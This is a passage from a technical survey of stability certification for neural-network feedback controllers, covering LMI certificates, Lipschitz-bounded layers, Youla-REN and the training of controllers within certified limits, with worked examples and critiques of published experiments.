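4.5x(−x + q) + (q + 5x)(0.5x − q) = −2x² − q²,

which is negative unless x and q are both zero. The loop is therefore stable, even though L may be five times the small-gain limit.

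Jin and Lavaei present the ordinary Lipschitz inequality as a special case of their constraint. This holds for a policy with one input and one output, but with several inputs, separate intervals can be looser than a Lipschitz bound. An engineer who knows both kinds of bound can add them to the LMI, each with its own multiplier.

The assumption π(0) = 0 also matters during training. The certificate covers a policy whose weights keep changing, but if learning also changes the biases, π(0) may drift from zero and act as a persistent disturbance. For a fixed policy and a linear plant, incremental stability does not require π(0) = 0. The intervals hold between any two states, so the same LMI proves that trajectories converge to one another.

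### When the certificate is necessary as well as sufficient

If the semidefinite program fails, some policy within the intervals may destabilise the plant, or the method may just be too weak to prove stability. For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei attribute this weakness to the step that splits each output into separate terms qᵢⱼ.

In the surrogate system, the plant is the same, but each policy output is a sum of components, one for each state. In output i, the component for state j must lie between aᵢⱼxⱼ and bᵢⱼxⱼ, but it may depend on all the states. The path argument shows that any policy within the derivative bounds can be decomposed this way. If the surrogate is stable for all allowed components, the original loop is therefore stable for all allowed policies.

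The necessity theorem is that if the surrogate is stable for all allowed components, the semidefinite program has a solution. The components here are operators on whole signals, so they may have memory, and their inequalities have to hold only when summed over time.

The proof considers any nonzero signal q that drives the plant, and the plant's response x. If q and x satisfied all the summed inequalities, some allowed operator would map x back to q, and the loop would sustain these signals without external input. Stability of the surrogate rules this out, so at least one of the sums must be negative.

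For each q of unit energy, the sums form a point with one coordinate for each pair of output and state. The closure of the set of these points is convex, because adding a scaled copy of one signal to a delayed, scaled copy of another gives a point that approaches a weighted average of their two points as the delay grows. This works because the plant does not change over time, so it responds to both copies in the same way, and the interaction between them vanishes with increasing delay. A hyperplane then separates this convex set from the points whose coordinates are all nonnegative, and its coefficients are the multipliers λᵢⱼ. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, a close relative of the bounded real lemma, supplies the matrix P.

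So the program loses nothing for the surrogate, but the surrogate allows behaviour that no real policy can produce. The rotating plant from earlier,

x₁(k+1) = −0.9x₂(k) + u(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.9x₁(k),

illustrates the difference, although it runs in discrete time. Suppose that both partial derivatives lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. The surrogate may then output −0.1 − 0.09 = −0.19 at the state (1, 0.9) and 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 at (1, −0.9). With the opposite outputs at the opposite states, the loop cycles forever through (±1, ±0.9), so no certificate can exist.

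No real policy within these bounds can do this, because it would need a slope of at least 0.211, as shown earlier. Separate intervals barely help here, because the small-gain test already covers derivative bounds up to 0.0998.

### Flight formation and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tested the certificate on two nonlinear problems in which several controllers act on local information. In both, a linear controller already stabilises the system, and reinforcement learning adds a correction to improve performance.

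In the first problem, four aircraft must form a pattern at fixed distances from one another. Each learned controller receives only the distances to its neighbours. The model has 15 states, and gravity contributes a term sin θ for each aircraft's roll angle θ. Jin and Lavaei treat the remainder sin θ − θ as an uncertain component with slopes between −1 and 0, which holds for angles up to 90 degrees.

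The second problem is frequency control in a standard model of the New England power grid with 39 buses (the nodes where generators, loads and lines meet). After a disturbance, each generator adjusts its mechanical power to restore the frequency, using measurements from a fixed set of other generators. The nonlinear terms depend on the phase differences between generators, and the certificate assumes that these differences stay below 60 degrees.

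| | Flight formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit from one Lipschitz bound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Limit when zero intervals mark the unused measurements | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Limit with one-sided intervals as well | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Cost with the linear controller alone | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Cost with the learned controllers | 41.0 | 23.9 |

The limits in the second row use only which measurements each controller is designed to receive. They are 50 per cent higher than the plain Lipschitz limits in both problems, although Jin and Lavaei describe the increase from 0.4 to 0.6 as a doubling.

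The one-sided intervals have weaker support. During training, Jin and Lavaei noticed that many of the partial derivatives kept the same sign. If a derivative had been positive over recent iterations, they gave it the interval [−0.1l, l], where l is the Lipschitz limit under test. But the theorem requires the interval to hold at every state, and they monitored the derivatives only at states visited in training. The limits of 2.5 and 1.1 therefore depend on unproven bounds. All the limits also depend on the angles staying within their assumed ranges, which the semidefinite program does not establish.

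Jin and Lavaei rescale the policy's weights during training to keep its Lipschitz constant l within a certified limit l₀. If l exceeds l₀, they multiply the weights of each of the network's n layers by (l₀/l)^(1/n). For a five-layer network with l = 2.4 and l₀ = 1.2, the factor is 0.87. The product of layer norms then falls to exactly l₀, and the LipSDP bound scales in the same way. The true constant of a network with biases may not scale this way, because the biases stay the same while the weights shrink. Rescaling also leaves the sign of every weight unchanged, so it can't enforce a one-sided interval.

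They also penalized abrupt changes in the control input and steep policies. In the flight problem, a network with one hidden layer of five neurons learned most efficiently, but only with these penalties. They averaged the learning curves for this problem over three runs. The costs in the table come from one typical task in each problem. The learned controllers reduced the cost by 30 per cent for the aircraft, where the policy had five layers, and by 53 per cent for the power grid.

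On the power grid, Jin and Lavaei also trained policies without limiting their derivatives. These policies at first did slightly better than the certified ones. After about 500 iterations their performance began to deteriorate, and they eventually lost all their improvement and started to destabilise the grid. Their Lipschitz constants kept growing over the same period. This result supports limiting the gain, but it does not test the certificate, because Jin and Lavaei attribute the deterioration partly to noisy gradients and sensitivity to the step size.

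The method's practical advantage is that the certificate does not depend on the network's exact parameters, so an engineer can solve the LMI once, before training starts. Jin and Lavaei (2018) stress this independence for the same power-grid problem in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Smoothness for Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*.

### Proving the derivative bounds

The observed intervals still have to be proved. For a network with one hidden layer, computing global intervals takes only a few additions. The partial derivative of output i with respect to state j is a sum over the neurons, where each term is the product of two weights and the activation's slope, which is between 0 and 1. The sum of the negative weight products is therefore a lower bound on the derivative, and the sum of the positive ones is an upper bound. For 2tanh(x) − 0.1tanh(3x), the weight products are 2 and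 −0.3, so the derivative lies in [−0.3, 2].

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, computes narrower intervals for the partial derivatives of deeper networks over a box of states. The algorithm first finds an interval for each neuron's input, then the range of the neuron's slope on that interval. It then uses interval arithmetic to multiply the weight matrices and slope ranges layer by layer. For the policy tanh(x₁ + x₂) with both states between −0.5 and 0.5, the neuron's input lies in [−1, 1]. Both partial derivatives therefore lie in [0.42, 1], which proves they are positive throughout the box.

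Like the intervals for local sectors, these can be too wide because the calculation treats the neurons as if they varied independently. Davydov reduces this error by dividing the region into smaller boxes.

Davydov uses the intervals to prove contraction directly. Contraction requires a symmetric matrix built from the plant, the policy and the metric to have no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region. Davydov replaces each diagonal entry by its largest possible value and each off-diagonal entry by its largest possible magnitude, and checks whether the largest eigenvalue of the resulting single matrix is positive. In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, this test was enough to train a controller and a metric that provably satisfy the contraction condition.

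Taking magnitudes loses the signs of the off-diagonal entries. The 3 × 3 matrix with −1 on the diagonal and −0.6 everywhere else has a largest eigenvalue of −0.4. Replacing the off-diagonal entries with their magnitudes raises it to 0.2, and the test fails. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) instead checks the interval matrix for every pattern of signs, which would certify this example. The number of patterns doubles with each additional state, so the method is practical only for small plants.

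Both methods give interval bounds that are valid only in a region of the state space, so an engineer who wants to use them in Jin and Lavaei's LMI first has to show separately that the state stays in that region.

### Reducing the network half to its last two layers

Intervals for partial derivatives don't capture how the network's neurons interact. Wang and colleagues start from the full-order test and remove as much of the network as they can. An earlier version, presented at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, covered a linear plant and a network. The September 2026 version adds disturbances and uncertain components.

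The splitting lemma divides the full-order test into a plant half and a network half, linked by a quadratic function with matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The small-gain test fixes all three matrices, while the full-order test leaves them free but has a network half as large as the network itself. The reduced test fixes Y₁ and the multipliers of all layers except the last, and the solver chooses Y₂, Y₃, the last layer's multipliers and P.

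The fixed multipliers come from a scalable Lipschitz routine such as ECLipsE, which produces a multiplier for every neuron as it bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The reduced test uses both the multipliers and the bound. An exact Lipschitz constant from mixed-integer programming would not work here because it comes without multipliers.

Once the early multipliers are fixed, the early layers can be eliminated by completing squares. Take the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) with the controller

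u = −0.9tanh(tanh(x)).

The small-gain sum is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the small-gain test fails. Let δw₁ and δw₂ be the changes in the two neurons' outputs. The factor −0.9 moves into the plant, so the linking function depends on δx and δw₂. If Y₁ is first set to −1, the routine ECLipsE-Fast gives the first neuron a multiplier of 1. The solver can then choose P = 1.4, Y₂ = 1.14, Y₃ = −0.63 and a multiplier of 1 for the second neuron.

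With these values, the plant half has to satisfy

1.4(0.5δx − 0.9δw₂)² − 1.4δx² < −δx² − 1.26δxδw₂ + 1.14δw₂².

It does, because the left side minus the right side is −0.05δx² − 0.006δw₂². The network half requires

−δx² − 1.26δxδw₂ + 1.14δw₂² + 2δw₁(δx − δw₁) + 2δw₂(δw₁ − δw₂) < 0.

Collecting the terms with δx into one square turns the left side into

−(δx − δw₁ + 0.63δw₂)² − δw₁² + 0.74δw₁δw₂ − 0.46δw₂².

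The squared term is never positive, so it is enough to check the last three terms, which involve only the changes in the two layers' outputs. Their sum is negative unless both changes are zero, because 0.74² = 0.55 is less than 4 × 0.46 = 1.84. The loop is therefore stable.

In a deeper network, the same elimination removes δx, then δw₁, then δw₂, until only the last two layers remain. Each step produces the next ellipsoid matrix of the ECLipsE recursion. It also changes the term that links the state to the last layer, so the method must carry a second matrix from layer to layer. The elimination leaves products of Y₃ with itself, which an LMI can't contain. Wang and colleagues remove these products by adding a block of extra rows.

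The resulting network condition has one row for each neuron in the last two layers, plus rows for the plant's states and external signals. In tests with a one-state plant and 50 neurons per layer, it has 104 rows at any depth. The full-order LMI has 3,004 rows at 60 layers and 250,004 rows at 5,000 layers.

Common controllers benefit much less from the reduced test. The method moves a linear output layer into the plant, so the last hidden layer counts as the "last layer". If a controller has two hidden layers and a linear output, the last two layers are therefore the whole network, and the reduced test saves nothing.

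### Alternating between the network and the plant

The starting value of Y₁ does not depend on the plant, so it may be a poor choice. Wang and colleagues improve it with an alternating algorithm. For a chosen bound on the incremental gain, each round has three steps.

1. Run the Lipschitz routine for the current Y₁ and keep the early multipliers. An ordinary routine assumes Y₁ = −I, so the algorithm first rescales the network's inputs to match the current Y₁.
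2. Fix Y₁ and the early multipliers, and solve for P, Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's multipliers. The solver minimises a number ν, which measures how far the plant half is from holding. If ν is negative, the algorithm stops and returns CERTIFIED.
3. Otherwise, fix Y₂, Y₃ and all the multipliers, and solve for a new P and Y₁, again minimising ν. If ν is still not negative, begin the next round with the new Y₁.

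In the third step, the network half becomes small again. Eliminating the layers backwards from the output reduces it to the condition Y₁ ≺ Θ, where Θ is a known matrix. A larger Y₁ makes the plant half easier to satisfy, but Y₁ must stay below Θ.

The third step never increases ν, since the old Y₁ is still feasible. But a new round can undo the progress, because the Lipschitz routine selects multipliers that give a small Lipschitz bound, and these may not suit the plant. Steady improvement is therefore not guaranteed, and the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds. Wang and colleagues set the limit at ten in their experiments, but a few rounds were usually enough, and sometimes one was.

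If the rounds run out, the algorithm returns UNKNOWN. The loop may still be stable, and even the full-order test may still succeed, because the alternating search can miss solutions. Every solution it does find also solves the full-order LMI, so the reduced test can't succeed where the full-order test fails.

### Measured gain bounds on deep synthetic networks

Wang and colleagues compared the tests on two linear plants, one with a single state and one with five. Each loop contained an uncertain component, described by two quadratic constraints. The networks had 50 neurons per layer and between 20 and 5,000 layers. With each test, they computed an upper bound on the incremental gain from a disturbance to an output by lowering a trial value in steps of 0.01 and keeping the smallest one certified. They ran all the tests on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

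They combined the small-gain and reduced tests with six Lipschitz routines: ECLipsE, four of its faster variants, and LipDiff, which uses gradient steps to approach the LipSDP optimum. The next table gives the smallest and largest bounds from the routines that finished. Smaller bounds are better.

| Plant and test | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, full-order | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |
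| One state, small gain | 7.40–10.75 | 7.14–9.16 | 7.35–14.74 | 7.61–10.61 |
| One state, reduced | 6.51–8.60 | 6.46–7.71 | 6.49–10.32 | 6.92–8.52 |
| Five states, full-order | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Five states, small gain | 9.82–11.60 | 9.20–11.57 | 9.72–12.45 | 10.29–11.48 |
| Five states, reduced | 7.91–9.23 | 7.75–9.21 | 7.98–9.20 | 7.72–8.91 |

A version of the full-order test that uses chordal decomposition gave the same bounds and also ran out of memory at 80 layers and above. Up to 100 layers, LipDiff gave the lowest bound for both the small-gain and the reduced test. At 5,000 layers, LipDiff also ran out of memory and ECLipsE did not finish within an hour, so only the variants with explicit formulas for the multipliers still worked. The best of these gave bounds of 6.92 and 7.72 with the reduced test, compared with 7.61 and 10.29 with the small-gain test.

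Within each small-gain entry, the plant, the network and the test are the same, so the spread comes entirely from the Lipschitz routine. For the one-state plant at 100 layers, changing the routine doubles the bound from 7.35 to 14.74. An engineer who used only the ECLipsE variant that gives the higher value would greatly overestimate the loop's sensitivity.

The best small-gain bound and the full-order bound differ by 0.73 for the one-state plant at 60 layers and by 1.52 for the five-state plant. LipDiff and the full-order test use the same facts about the neurons, so this difference mostly reflects the information lost when a single gain replaces the network. The reduced test recovers more than 90 per cent of the difference in both cases.

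Whether a better Lipschitz bound or a better stability test helps more depends on the plant. With one state and 100 layers, the bound matters more, since small gain with the best routine gives 7.35, well below the 10.32 that the reduced test gives with the worst routine. With five states, the reduced test gives 9.20 even with the worst routine, while small gain gives 9.72 with the best, so the choice of test matters more. A plausible reason is that a single gain does not distinguish between directions, and more states mean more directions.

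The published small-gain bounds are also somewhat higher than they need to be. Wang and colleagues fix the weight of the Lipschitz constraint at 1, as the earlier comparison with the bound of 5.44 showed. Making this weight an unknown would add one variable to the LMI and could lower the bound but not raise it. Some of the reduced test's advantage may therefore come from this restriction, but the experiments don't show how much.

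In a separate timing experiment with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers, the reduced test took about as long as the small-gain test. These times cover one run at the final gain value and exclude the search for that value.

These numbers don't show how close the bounds are to the loops' true gains, because even the full-order result is an upper bound and Wang and colleagues report no lower bounds from simulation. They also give one result per depth, so the tables don't show how much the bounds vary between networks of the same size. The networks did not learn a control task, and few practical controllers have even 20 layers.

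### Spacecraft docking

The docking study uses a controller of more realistic size. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another in orbit, and the controller updates its thrust every second. Wang and colleagues took the equations of motion from a public verification benchmark but built a new control loop, in which a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects an LQR controller. They trained the network by supervised learning to imitate a bounded nonlinear correction.

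The bounds on the incremental gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's position and velocity were as follows.

| Test | Best Lipschitz routine | Worst Lipschitz routine |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 1.79 | 2.10 |
| Reduced | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| Full-order | 1.15 (no routine needed) | |

The choice of test matters more than the choice of routine, as it did for the five-state plant. The best small-gain bound exceeds the full-order bound by 56 per cent, and the best reduced bound exceeds it by 7 per cent.

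Two features of the reduced test could explain the improvement. Y₃ records the direction of the network's response, and Y₁ can rescale the states, which here mix metres with metres per second. Choosing better units for the small-gain test could provide much of the benefit of rescaling. Wang and colleagues report results only for the complete algorithm, so the contribution of each feature is unknown.

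The full-order test is still the better choice for this controller because it gives the lowest bound and its LMI, with 522 rows, fits on the laptop. The reduced test's network condition has 266 rows, about half as many. The reduced test would be more useful for a controller too large for the full-order test, but the only such networks in the experiments are the synthetic ones.

Every test that finished, including small gain with the loosest routine, certified every loop in these experiments. The results therefore compare the sizes of the gain bounds, not how many stable loops each test accepts. The reduced test can certify a loop that small gain rejects, such as the one with u = −0.9tanh(tanh(x)), but the experiments include no trained controller for which this happens.

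## Training controllers to stay within a Lipschitz limit

Before choosing an architecture, an engineer can also use the small-gain test to compute the largest Lipschitz bound that guarantees a stable loop. If the engineer then trains only networks within that bound, every network produced during training keeps the loop stable, including partly trained ones.

### Computing the limit from the plant

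For a linear plant with a given linear controller K, the semidefinite program described earlier finds the Lipschitz limit. But the limit depends on K, so it is better to choose the two together. Take the continuous-time plant ẋ = x + u with u = Kx + r(x), where r is the network. The closed loop is ẋ = (1 + K)x + r(x). With K = −2 it is stable for every r with a Lipschitz bound below 1, and with K = −5 the limit rises to 4. The larger gain also allows more controllers, since the slope of u may lie anywhere between −9 and −1 instead of between −3 and −1. However, training then starts from a more aggressive controller than the task may need. In discrete time, no choice of K raises the limit above 1/|b| for the plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k).

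Talukder and Kumar, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, search for K, L and a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx together. Their plant is nonlinear, and some of its parameters may vary within known ranges. The engineer specifies a safe region that the state must not leave. The algorithm starts with a K that stabilises the linearised plant for all parameter values, with L = 0 and the region shrunk to the origin. Each round raises L and enlarges the region by fixed amounts, then looks for a new certificate. The matrix inequality contains products of K and P, so the solver first adjusts K with P fixed and then P with K fixed. The search ends when a round fails or after a preset number of rounds.

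In Talukder and Kumar's example with two states and two control inputs, all 20 rounds succeeded and L reached 1.1, the highest value their settings allowed. The plant may therefore tolerate a larger L, although they call this value maximal. K grew with L, as in the scalar example. The gain from the second state to the second input rose in magnitude from 0.90 to 2.17.

The limit of 1.1 is also conservative because the quadratic constraint requires only that each output respond to each state with a slope of at most L. With two states, this allows controllers whose Lipschitz constant is 2.2 in the largest-entry norm that Talukder and Kumar use.

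They then trained a network with five hidden neurons by reinforcement learning. Over 40 simulated runs, the median utility was 4.92 per cent better than with an LQR controller. This is weak evidence for the network, because the LQR baseline doesn't match the task. The reward gives control effort a weight of 0.1, but the LQR gain printed in the paper solves the design equation for a weight of 1. With the matching weight, the two main feedback gains would be about 3.1 and 2.4 instead of 0.84 and 0.50. These are close to the K that the algorithm found, so some or all of the improvement may come from K.

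### Penalties, rescaling and normalised layers

The simplest way to limit a network's slope is to train it with a penalty that grows with its Lipschitz bound. The penalty alone does not guarantee that the bound stays within the limit, because training will favour a steeper network if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Talukder and Kumar therefore also rescale all the weights whenever the bound exceeds the limit, as Jin and Lavaei do. Talukder and Kumar's penalty had a coefficient of only 10⁻¹⁵, so it can hardly have influenced the result.

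Whichever method enforces the limit, a loose bound restricts the controller more than necessary. Multiplying the layer norms of Talukder and Kumar's trained network gives a Lipschitz bound of 0.82. Adding up the contributions of its five neurons, using the published weights, gives a bound of 0.52. If the limit had been 0.8, their algorithm would have shrunk the weights even though the network already met the limit.

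A tighter option is to impose the LipSDP inequality during training, which Pauli and colleagues did by solving part of the semidefinite program as they trained the network. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) note in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* that the recorded training times were almost 50 times longer than for unconstrained networks.

Spectral normalisation takes much less computation. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every layer has norm 1, and then multiplies the network by the desired limit. The guarantee is sound, but it rests on the product of layer norms and so excludes many networks that do respect the limit. Consider a ramp that is flat, rises with slope 1 and then levels off, like a controller that saturates:

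relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

A ramp that rises with slope 1 between two flat sections has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To produce it, a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a neuron for each of the two kinks, with incoming and outgoing weights that multiply to 1 in magnitude. The magnitudes of these products add up to 2, but spectral normalisation that gives both layers norm 1 limits the sum to 1. The normalised network can therefore produce the ramp with at most half the slope, however many neurons it has.

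### A layer that respects the limit for all parameter values

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, remove this restriction without solving a semidefinite program. Their method computes the weights from other parameters, which can take any value. The resulting weights always satisfy a LipSDP inequality for the chosen limit, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network.

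The building block is the sandwich layer, which maps an input h to

g(h) = √2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h + b).

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The entries of Ψ are exponentials of free parameters, which makes them positive. The Cayley transform, a matrix formula that produces orthonormal columns, turns two arbitrary matrices into a suitable A and B. With a single neuron and a free number y, the formula gives

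A = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²),  B = −2y/(1 + y²),

and the squares of these two numbers add up to 1 for every y.

To see why the layer's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1, take two inputs that differ by δh. Let δv = √2 Ψ⁻¹Bδh be the resulting change in the neurons' inputs, δw the change in their outputs, and s = Ψδw. The layer's output changes by δg = √2 Aᵀs. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

‖δg‖² = 2‖s‖² − 2‖Bᵀs‖².

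The slope restriction gives δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron. Multiplying each inequality by the square of the neuron's entry in Ψ and adding them up gives

‖s‖² ≤ √2 sᵀBδh.

Substituting this into the previous line yields

‖δg‖² ≤ 2√2 sᵀBδh − 2‖Bᵀs‖² = ‖δh‖² − ‖δh − √2 Bᵀs‖².

The last term only subtracts, so ‖δg‖ ≤ ‖δh‖. The squared entries of Ψ have the same role as LipSDP's multipliers, one per neuron, except that training adjusts them together with the weights.

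A chain of these layers also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by √L raises the limit to L. The ramp can be written exactly in this form, with Ψ = I, B = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and A = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2. In ordinary form, its two weight matrices each have norm √2, which spectral normalisation would rule out.

Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that any feedforward network satisfying the LipSDP inequality for the limit L has this form. The architecture can therefore represent every feedforward network that LipSDP can certify for that limit with positive multipliers. But it is also as loose as LipSDP. Under a limit of 1, for example, the pair c·relu(x) − c·relu(−x) can have a slope of at most 0.5.

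The idea came from work on equilibrium networks, in which the neurons' outputs z are found by solving an equation such as z = φ(Wz + Ux + b) instead of being computed layer by layer. Revay and colleagues found a formula that builds W from unconstrained matrices so that the equation always has exactly one solution and the network stays within a chosen Lipschitz limit. Their networks include ordinary feedforward ones as a special case, but Wang and Manchester report that methods of this kind did not scale to large deep networks until they used the layer structure.

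Controllers often also need to output zero at the origin and stay within the actuator's range. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) subtract the network's output at the origin and clip the control input, neither of which raises the Lipschitz constant. They train the controller together with a neural Lyapunov function, which a separate program then verifies. They use the Lipschitz limits for a different purpose, to derive bounds on higher derivatives that speed up the verification. They acknowledge that such limits make networks less expressive, and suggest raising the controller's limit if it proves too restrictive.

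### What a low limit costs

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, measured how the Lipschitz limit affects reward and robustness. They chose the limits by hand instead of deriving them from a plant, so their results show how much a limit reduces performance but don't include a stability proof.

The first task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it with a torque of at most 1 newton metre. The best policy abruptly reverses the torque at certain states. Under a Lipschitz limit of 4, a network can move its output from −1 to 1 only if its input changes by at least 0.5, so the switch becomes gradual. This had little effect on the final reward, which was −157 with sandwich layers and a limit of 4, and −153 without a limit. The limited policy could still hold the pendulum upright when measurements arrived 0.1 seconds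 late or when an adversary altered them by up to 0.11, but the unconstrained policy could not in either case.

Across ten random initialisations for each setting, robustness declined smoothly as the limit rose. Performance suffered at a limit of 3, and Barbara and colleagues suggest that the network could no longer represent any good policy at that limit. The useful range of limits therefore had a fairly sharp lower end, which an engineer could not have found from the plant's gain.

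In the video game Pong, where the network sees the screen and moves a paddle, the choice of layer mattered as much as the limit. No policy with spectral normalisation or almost orthogonal layers, which both rely on the product of norms, learned to win at any limit up to 20. A policy built from sandwich layers with a limit of 10 learned to win, and lost only when the image noise would have made the game hard for a person too. The sandwich policies did worse at a limit of 5, though longer training might have improved them. These results come from four initialisations per setting.

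For networks that imitate an expert, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) expresses the worst-case loss of reward under perturbed measurements as the sum of two terms. The first is an interpolation error, which reflects how well the network reproduces the expert, and the second is a robustness term that depends on the network's Lipschitz constant. Lowering the Lipschitz limit reduces the robustness term but can increase the interpolation error.

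A single global limit can also be too coarse. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single constant suits every region of the state space, so a global limit can rule out the optimal policy. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) raises a similar objection to applying the same limit in every direction, as earlier work on humanoid robots typically did. That work used Lipschitz limits mainly to suppress oscillation.

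A low Lipschitz limit can make it impossible to stabilise an unstable plant. For example, no controller with a limit below 0.2 can stabilise x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). Adding an inner controller removes this problem. If u = −1.2x + r(x), the linear term already stabilises the plant, so the full limit on r can be used to improve performance.

But an inner controller of this kind doesn't help with a task that needs a steep response, such as the pendulum's switching torque, because the limit still applies to r and the small-gain test still treats every reaction to the state as potentially destabilizing.

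### Letting the network react only to prediction errors

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara and colleagues change the network's input to only the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The predictions come from an observer, which runs a copy of the plant model. The network adds its output to that of a base controller, which stabilises the plant. The design follows the Youla parameterisation, which control theorists developed in the 1970s to describe all linear controllers that stabilise a linear plant.

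For a linear plant with an exact model, the network can't influence its own input. Suppose that the plant is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), where w is a disturbance, and that it measures y = Cx. The observer computes

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + H(y(k) − Cx̂(k)),

where the matrix H determines how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. Subtracting the two equations gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

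e(k+1) = (A − HC)e(k) + w(k).

The control input appears in both equations and cancels, so the prediction error depends only on the disturbance and the initial error. No feedback loop passes through the network, so there is no loop gain to restrict, and the network can have any finite Lipschitz constant.

A scalar example shows how much freedom this gives. Take the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with exact measurements of the state and no base controller, since the plant is already stable. A controller u = −5x turns this into x(k+1) = −4.5x(k) + w(k), which diverges. Now let the observer predict the next state as 0.5x(k) + u(k). Its prediction error is exactly the last disturbance, so a controller that multiplies this error by −5 gives

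x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 5w(k−1) + w(k),

which is stable. The controller may not be a good one, but no gain, however large, would make the loop diverge.

The network may have memory. Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which is contracting and has a finite incremental gain for any values of its free parameters, and call the complete controller Youla-REN. For linear plants, they prove that the loop is contracting for every such network, and that any controller that makes the loop contracting with a finite incremental gain can take this form. However, a REN of limited size can only approximate some of these controllers. The same results hold for nonlinear plants if the controller measures the full state.

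When the plant is nonlinear and the observer works from incomplete measurements, the control input may no longer cancel. Barbara and colleagues illustrate this with

x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + w(k)

and an observer that repeats this equation without w and never corrects itself. The network is u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0). Without a disturbance, trajectories converge to each other. With a constant disturbance of 2, trajectories from different starting points stay apart, so the loop isn't contracting. They do stay bounded, because in the long run the prediction error can't exceed 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, regardless of u. In general, Barbara and colleagues prove that trajectories end up in a tube around the undisturbed trajectory, with a width proportional to the size of the disturbance.

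### Where the small-gain limit returns

If the model is wrong, the prediction error depends on the control input again. Suppose the scalar plant is really x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + u(k) + w(k), but the observer still uses 0.5. The prediction error becomes 0.1x(k) + w(k). The plant's gain from control input to state is 2.5, so the gain from control input to prediction error is 0.25, and the network's Lipschitz bound must stay below 4. This limit is exact because multiplying the prediction error by 4 gives x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + 0.4x(k−1) when w is zero, which allows a constant nonzero state to persist.

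A network that acts directly on the state would need a Lipschitz constant below 0.4. The limit is ten times higher with the observer because only a tenth of each state reaches the network, and a better model would raise the limit further.

Barbara and colleagues state this condition for general plants and refine it with frequency filters. A plain small-gain limit restricts the network equally at all frequencies, although the plant and the model may differ much more at some frequencies than at others. A filter in front of the network lets it respond strongly at frequencies where the difference is small.

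The method was tested on a linearised cart-pole system, in which a cart has to balance a pole of uncertain mass. The model used a mass of 0.2 kilograms, while the actual mass lay between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The table lists the Lipschitz limits derived from the small-gain test.

| Network acts on | Filter | Lipschitz limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | yes | 1.7 |
| Prediction errors | no | 120 |
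| Measurements directly | yes | 0.15 |

The limits in the first and last rows apply to filtered signals, and the two filters differ in strength by a factor of 20. After adjusting for this, the network that acts on prediction errors may respond about 230 times as strongly at every frequency as the one that acts on measurements. Performance followed the same order. Removing the filter raised the final cost, and feeding measurements directly to the network caused what Barbara and colleagues describe as an extreme drop in performance.

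The full version performed nearly as well as the best time-invariant linear controller designed with knowledge of the true mass. An ordinary recurrent network with no Lipschitz limit, added to the same base controller, did well over most of the range of masses but became unstable for light poles. The two controllers behaved almost alike within the training horizon, and the instability appeared only in longer runs.

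Another experiment used a linear plant whose optimal controller lies very close to the boundary of instability. RENs that acted directly on measurements seemed stable during the 100 seconds of each training run but diverged in longer tests. In ten runs with different random seeds, Youla-REN stayed stable throughout training and approached the optimal cost. In a third experiment, the cost penalized only control effort, so it was lowest when the controller did nothing and let the plant diverge. Youla-REN reduced this cost while keeping the loop stable.

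These experiments used small simulated systems with known equations. The guarantee depends on a stabilising base controller and a good observer. For a plant with model error, the engineer also needs an upper bound on the gain from the network's output to the prediction error. Barbara and colleagues consider tight estimates of this gain key to using the method on complex systems such as robots.

### ContractionPPO: Lipschitz limits on a policy and a metric

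*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) applies Lipschitz limits to legged robots. It trains a policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and, in parallel, a second network that outputs a contraction metric M(x). The training objective penalises states where, under this metric, trajectories fail to converge at a rate set by α. Spectral normalisation limits the Lipschitz constants of both networks. The metric network uses information available only in simulation, and the robot runs only the policy.

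The theory is meant to derive a contraction rate from these limits. It assumes that:

- the robot's equations of motion are smooth;
- the policy's slope is at most L_π and the metric's slope at most L_M;
- the plant's terms, the joint torques and the sensitivity of the measurements to the state all have known bounds;
- the eigenvalues of M stay between two positive limits;
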